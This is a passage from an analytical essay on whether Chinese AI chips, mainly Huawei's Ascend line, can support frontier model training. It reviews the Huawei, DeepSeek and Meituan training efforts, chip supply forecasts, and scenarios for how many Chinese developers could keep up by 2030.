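There are reasons to doubt these scores. Before its later training, Pangu Ultra scored 97% on the reading test RACE-High, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V3, but only 61% on another reading test, DROP, compared with 89% for V3. This unevenness suggests that some of the training data resembled particular tests. The dispute over whether Huawei copied Alibaba's weights for a different model, Pangu Pro MoE, is another reason to want outside checks. I think the papers are better evidence that Ascend clusters can complete a large pretraining run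 than of where the models ranked.

### DeepSeek's attempt and DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's experience was much worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials, and had run into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving.

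The report relied on unnamed sources, but it is compatible with Huawei's results from the same spring. Pangu Ultra MoE has almost the same design as DeepSeek's own models, so the design was probably not the obstacle. Huawei's team could get help from the people who had built the chips and software and could spend months tuning both, whereas DeepSeek was trying to release a model quickly.

Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict. Kumar and Sahu call the training hardware "contested" and mention several sources that suggest a mix of H800s and Ascend 910Cs. 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and adapted it to Ascend only for serving. An American official gave a third account, in which DeepSeek used Blackwell chips.

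The best technical evidence makes it unlikely that DeepSeek pretrained the smaller version of V4 entirely on Ascends. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, Will DePue looked in published weights for traces of their initial values, then searched for the hardware that would produce those values. The smaller V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both matched Blackwell, as did recent models from MiniMax and Ant. The match is not proof, because a developer could create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train on another, but that would be an odd thing to do for a model of this size.

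Chinese chips played a part in serving V4. Kumar and Sahu report that DeepSeek and Huawei worked together before the launch, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products by launch day. DeepSeek's engineers tested their method of overlapping communication and computation on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and found that it made serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

Other teams have post-trained V4 on Ascends. The Shenzhen government announced that a team had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all the model's weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes similar work on one of Huawei's large linked systems. Post-training is harder than serving a model, but the team started from weights that DeepSeek had already pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling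 with training, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

DeepSeek apparently plans to try again. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on industry sources, that the company plans to train its next generation of models on Ascends. The main chip would be the Ascend 950, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

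### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card states that the company did the full training run on "AI ASIC superpods", without naming the chipmaker. It says that pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took millions of chip-days, and that the company never needed to go back to an earlier checkpoint. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Meituan used 50,000 chips.

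The published numbers are consistent with each other. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports a steady speed of over a trillion tokens a day. At that rate 35 trillion tokens would take about five weeks, and 数智前线 reports that pretraining took a little over a month. Each chip would have processed about 230 tokens per second, close to the 240 in Huawei's paper. Lambert and Brand also thought it very likely that Meituan had used only Chinese chips.

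The chips were almost certainly Huawei's. 数智前线 learned that they were Ascends, and 杨 mentions work on HCCL, Huawei's communication library. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes superpods of up to 48 machines. At eight chips per machine, that is 384 chips, the same number as in a CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs. Cunningham inferred that the chips were older 910Bs because Meituan described them as having little memory. Both clues could be right if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as a chip, since one die has half the memory. The training speed supports this, because by the usual rule of thumb 50,000 complete 910Cs would have run at only about 9% of peak, compared with 18% for 50,000 910Bs or single dies.

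Each chip used to train LongCat did about a fifth as much arithmetic as each H800 DeepSeek used. For training, the cluster was therefore equivalent to roughly 10,000 H800s, about half the 19,000 that the chips' rated 16-bit speed implies.

By Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 was a strong model when it came out. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ahead of GPT-5.5 (58.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (57.3%) but behind Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%). On GPQA, the science test, it scored 88.9%, below all five American models in the comparison. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so LongCat was probably less than five months behind in software engineering and more than that in science. Even if Meituan's testing somewhat favoured its own model, LongCat was probably within twelve months of the frontier in June. By early December those lags had grown by five months, unless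 Meituan had released a better model.

### Whether a start-up could do it

No start-up is known to have pretrained a near-frontier language model on Chinese chips, and the companies that succeeded had advantages that few start-ups could match. Huawei used its own chips. Meituan had been working with Ascends since 2023, was one of Huawei's largest internet customers for the chips, and could fund the work from its delivery business. 杨 reports that Meituan's engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and wrote their own operators to make results exactly repeatable, so that they could trace errors.

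Even small projects seem to need help from hardware suppliers. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on just 224 Hygon chips, which still required substantial software work with engineers from the server maker. Huawei can't send hundreds of engineers to every customer, so it would presumably help the largest ones first.

This could change if developers share their software. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. A start-up could then begin with code that DeepSeek had tested on its own models, much as Moonshot began with DeepSeek-V3's design. For now, a start-up without close support from Huawei would probably fail or take too long, since DeepSeek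 failed even with that support and some of China's best engineers. A successful V5 would be good evidence that the problem had become easier.

### Freeing Nvidia chips for training

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

Suppose a developer has Nvidia chips totaling 20,000 H100e. It uses 8,000 to serve users, 4,000 to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, and 8,000 for pretraining and experiments. If it serves users on Chinese chips instead, it can double the Nvidia compute for pretraining and experiments to 16,000 H100e. If it also generates the practice answers on Chinese chips, it can use all 20,000 for pretraining and experiments, 2.5 times as much as before.

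The second step is realistic because generating practice answers is much the same work as serving. Lambert and Brand expected Chinese developers to increasingly use domestic chips for this part of training. DeepSeek's communication method made such work up to 1.96 times as fast in the company's own tests. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a model generating answers on one make of chip may not behave exactly like the copy being trained on another. DeepSeek wrote its software to give identical results in training and serving, which is much harder across two makes of chip.

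The gain also stops once a developer has moved all its serving and answer generation to Chinese chips, because no Nvidia chips are still being used for that work. A start-up that has lost its rented Nvidia chips has none to free, so it would need Chinese chips that it could use for pretraining.

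## How many developers Chinese chips could support

Chinese chips will support more frontier developers only if their supply grows faster than r, the compute one developer needs. If supply doubled every year while r tripled, the number of developers it could support would fall by a third each year. That number would drop from nine to fewer than three in three years, even though China would have eight times as much compute.

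### How fast the need is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The number of chips per developer has grown more slowly because training runs have also become longer, by 1.4 times a year in Epoch AI's estimate. Chips therefore have to supply growth of about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Training compute for Chinese models has grown at nearly the same rate. Kimi K3's pretraining took about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's 19 months earlier, or roughly 3.5 times as much per year.

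Better training methods don't slow this growth for a developer that wants to stay a fixed time behind the leader. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer twelve months behind needs about 7% of the leader's current compute. If the leader's compute grows 3.5 times, the amount that developer needs also grows 3.5 times.

Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and thinks longer ones would be uneconomic, so further growth in training compute would have to come from more chips. Five leading American developers had 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly a third of the 20 million sold worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate while the five developers' share of it kept growing 3.5 times a year in absolute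 terms, they would need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth at the top labs could become tied to total chip production within a few years. Growth in the computing power a frontier developer needs will therefore probably slow from about 3.5 times a year towards 2.5 before 2030.

### Forecasts of Chinese supply

Epoch AI has the most detailed forecast of Huawei's output. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. That is more than twice the top of the Institute for Progress range that Feith cites. The 1.5 million chips include 750,000 that use slower, ordinary memory and that Huawei designed mainly for reading users' prompts. They also include 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in later.

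Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It forecasts that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM would grow 2.9 times a year, from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. Huawei's total output in 2028 would still be only slightly above its 2026 total, which includes chips made with the stockpile. The forecast assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of it. Grunewald also expected domestic chip production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT made more HBM.

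McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, based estimates of Huawei's output on the number of chips it might make. The median case assumes 1 million chips in 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s, and 2 million 950s in 2027. That is equivalent to about 630,000 H100s in 2026 and 1 million in 2027, a 1.6-fold increase. The high case doubles the chip count in both years, so the growth rate is the same. Huawei's 2027 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in the median case and 2% in the high case.

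In December 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Huawei would match Nvidia's H200 in the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. But Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

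Faster chips will not necessarily give China much more compute. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to become only about 20% denser over that time. Most of the gain must come from putting more silicon into each chip, so a wafer of 970s would supply only about a fifth more computing power than a wafer of 950s, and possibly less if the larger packages fail more often.

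Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. It expects China's supply of advanced wafers to grow 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the bank assumes SMIC will raise its monthly capacity by 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers each year until 2031, and that its yield will rise from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If that capacity grew by 40,000 a year and yields rose as Goldman assumes, China would produce nearly twelve times as much usable silicon by the end of 2030, with output multiplying by about 1.6 each year.

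Goldman still expects a shortage in 2035, when domestic factories would meet about two thirds of demand. Huxiu's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026) reports that Goldman forecasts demand growing 17% a year, which is far slower than the growth in a frontier developer's needs.

The research firm Bernstein expects the shortage to end much sooner. According to Aigazine, it projects that China will produce AI chips worth $16 billion in 2025, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when demand would be $88 billion. The value of output would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, although higher prices could account for some of that. Supply would also exceed only what Chinese customers are expected to buy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the hardware for the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would cost $200 billion, more than twice Bernstein's figure for all Chinese demand in 2028.

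Epoch AI's optimistic case gives the highest figure, with Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone. It assumes that China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase reasonable for CXMT. By the same arithmetic, tenfold growth would give Huawei about 7 to 10 million H100e.

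The table shows what these growth rates would do to a supply that is enough for ten developers at the start.

| Growth in Chinese supply per year | Developers after two years if need grows 2.5 times a year | If need grows 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (McGuire; Goldman's assumptions to 2030) | 4 | 2 |
| 1.8 times (Bernstein) | 5 | 3 |
| 2.9 times (Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only, 2026 to 2028) | 13 | 7 |
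| 3.9 times (Epoch AI, optimistic case, 2028 to 2030) | 24 | 12 |

The growth in the third row is less impressive than it looks because it starts from only 120,000 H100e. China's whole stock of domestic chips will probably grow much more slowly over those two years. It should be roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2026. If Huawei makes 1.5 million H100e over the next two years and other Chinese companies make 500,000, the stock will double, while the amount each developer needs will grow at least sixfold. Chinese chips would then support about a third as many developers at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Any increase in the number of developers would have to come after that and would depend mostly on memory.

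### Who would get the chips

Chinese chip designers compete for scarce manufacturing capacity at SMIC, and AI developers then compete for the chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the competition among chip designers. Huxiu quotes SMIC's Zhao Haijun as saying that the company gives priority to customers with whom it has long-standing commitments, and that a newcomer can't move ahead of them simply by offering more money.

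Huawei comes closest to selling chips to any developer that wants them. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes its ambition for Ascend chips to run all AI models. Huawei's own Pangu models mainly demonstrate the chips, so it has little reason to keep them from other developers. But when demand exceeds supply, it still has to choose which customers get chips. In the leaked transcript from July, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that large internet companies were getting more than 100,000 Huawei chips, compared with DeepSeek's 16,000. By Liang's conversion, 100,000 would equal about 57,500 H100e, enough for a frontier developer even by the higher estimate of r in 2026. DeepSeek's 16,000 would be less than half of the lower estimate.

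Liang also said that DeepSeek would accept prices two or three times as high, because production capacity was the only bottleneck. DeepSeek has since gained higher priority among buyers. Huxiu cites a Bloomberg report from September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, though delivery could take a year. Liang expected the first training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

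Going by the chips' ratings, that order equals about 81,000 H100e. By late 2027, r will be between 50,000 and 125,000 if it grows 2.5 times in a year, so the chips could keep DeepSeek near the frontier if they perform as well in training as their ratings suggest. But the order also equals half the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so one start-up's success in getting chips could easily leave another without enough. Besides money, DeepSeek can offer Huawei programming tools that make Ascends easier for other customers to use, and few other start-ups could offer as much.

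Alibaba and Baidu have more reason to favour their own models. At ChinaTalk's average ratings, the chips T-Head sold in 2025 equal about 38,000 H100e, and Kunlunxin's about 15,000. By the lower estimate of r, T-Head could have supplied one frontier developer, but only if Alibaba had kept most of the chips for training. Kunlunxin could not have supplied one. If each chipmaker mainly supplies one developer, the number of developers can't be much higher than the number of chipmakers with enough silicon and memory. The number of such chipmakers could rise slowly, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to lose a growing share of CXMT's HBM to Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba.

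The government could also decide how many developers get enough chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can have less total compute than the United States as long as it has enough in one place for at least one Chinese lab to keep up. It predicts that Beijing will build clusters of more than 100,000 chips for this purpose. China also launched a national programme in 2022 to pool computing power across the country. The programme could help small companies rent chips to serve users, but it would not give each of them a large training cluster.

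So far, Beijing has let several large internet companies share the few H200s China has imported, rather than concentrating them as CSIS predicts. Choosing a single winner would also be politically awkward, because Beijing would have to tell companies as powerful as Alibaba or Tencent to fall behind. It could still do so if the shortage became bad enough to threaten every Chinese developer.

Dividing chips equally among developers supports the most developers only when chips are plentiful, because equal shares of a small supply can leave everyone short. Suppose ten developers each need 100,000 H100e. If 300,000 are available, equal shares would give each developer only 30,000, whereas a seller could supply three favoured partners in full, or a government could give everything to one developer. With 1.5 million, equal shares would support all ten, while the other two arrangements would still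 support only three and one.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios below are illustrative, and small changes in their assumptions would change the results considerably. All three assume that r grows 2.5-fold a year, from 20,000–50,000 H100e in 2026 to roughly 0.8–2 million in 2030. They also assume that a quarter of China's chips go to frontier development and that other Chinese chipmakers add a third to Huawei's output. The totals include chips that China makes or imports from 2027 to 2030, but not smuggled or rented ones. The last column shows how the results change if r grows 3.5-fold a year instead.

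| Scenario | Assumption that drives it | Chips added, 2027 to 2030 (H100e) | Developers the chips could support | If need grows 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold and domestic output lags | Huawei makes 1 million H100e in 2028 and doubles its output each year after that | 10 million | 1 to 3 | None |
| Controls hold and domestic output surges | Memory production grows enough for Huawei to make 15 million H100e in 2030 | 27 million | 3 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
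| Controls are relaxed | China imports a tenth of Nvidia's output, and domestic output is as in the first scenario | 45 million | 5 to 14 | 1 to 3 |

In the first scenario, whether China has any frontier developers could depend on how it divides its chips. If eight companies equally shared a quarter of 10 million H100e, or 2.5 million, each would have about 310,000, far too few to be a frontier developer. The one to three developers in the table would therefore exist only if sellers or officials favoured them. Companies could get more chips by smuggling or renting them, but the November 2026 rule would make large clusters difficult to rent.

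The widening hypothesis depends on the second scenario. If eight companies shared the chips equally, each would have about 840,000 H100e, just above the lower estimate of r. China would then have about as many frontier developers as it probably has now, but they would no longer depend on American chips. If HBM production grew tenfold instead, a similar calculation gives two to five developers. That seems the most plausible result if the controls hold, since Epoch AI's optimistic case requires Chinese memory makers to exceed other forecasts of their capacity.

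The third scenario needs Beijing's consent as well as Washington's. Its assumption of a tenth of Nvidia's output is cautious by historical standards, because McGuire estimates that the company earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. McGuire also considered Nvidia selling China 3 million H200s in 2026. Split equally between Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, those chips would have given each company 750,000, about 19 times as many as had reached the whole mainland by November. IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales could shrink the American lead in compute produced in 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times.

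Money would probably keep the number of developers below 14 in this scenario. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much AI chip performance each year. If r grows 2.5 times a year, the chips one developer needs would still cost about eight times as much in 2030 as in 2026. Platform companies might afford that, but many start-ups would drop out for the same reasons as 01.AI, even if they could buy any Nvidia chip.

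A surge in domestic chip output would also take time to lead to new frontier models. In the second scenario, Huawei would make almost three quarters of its four-year output in 2030, so developers would release most of the models trained on those chips in 2031 or later.
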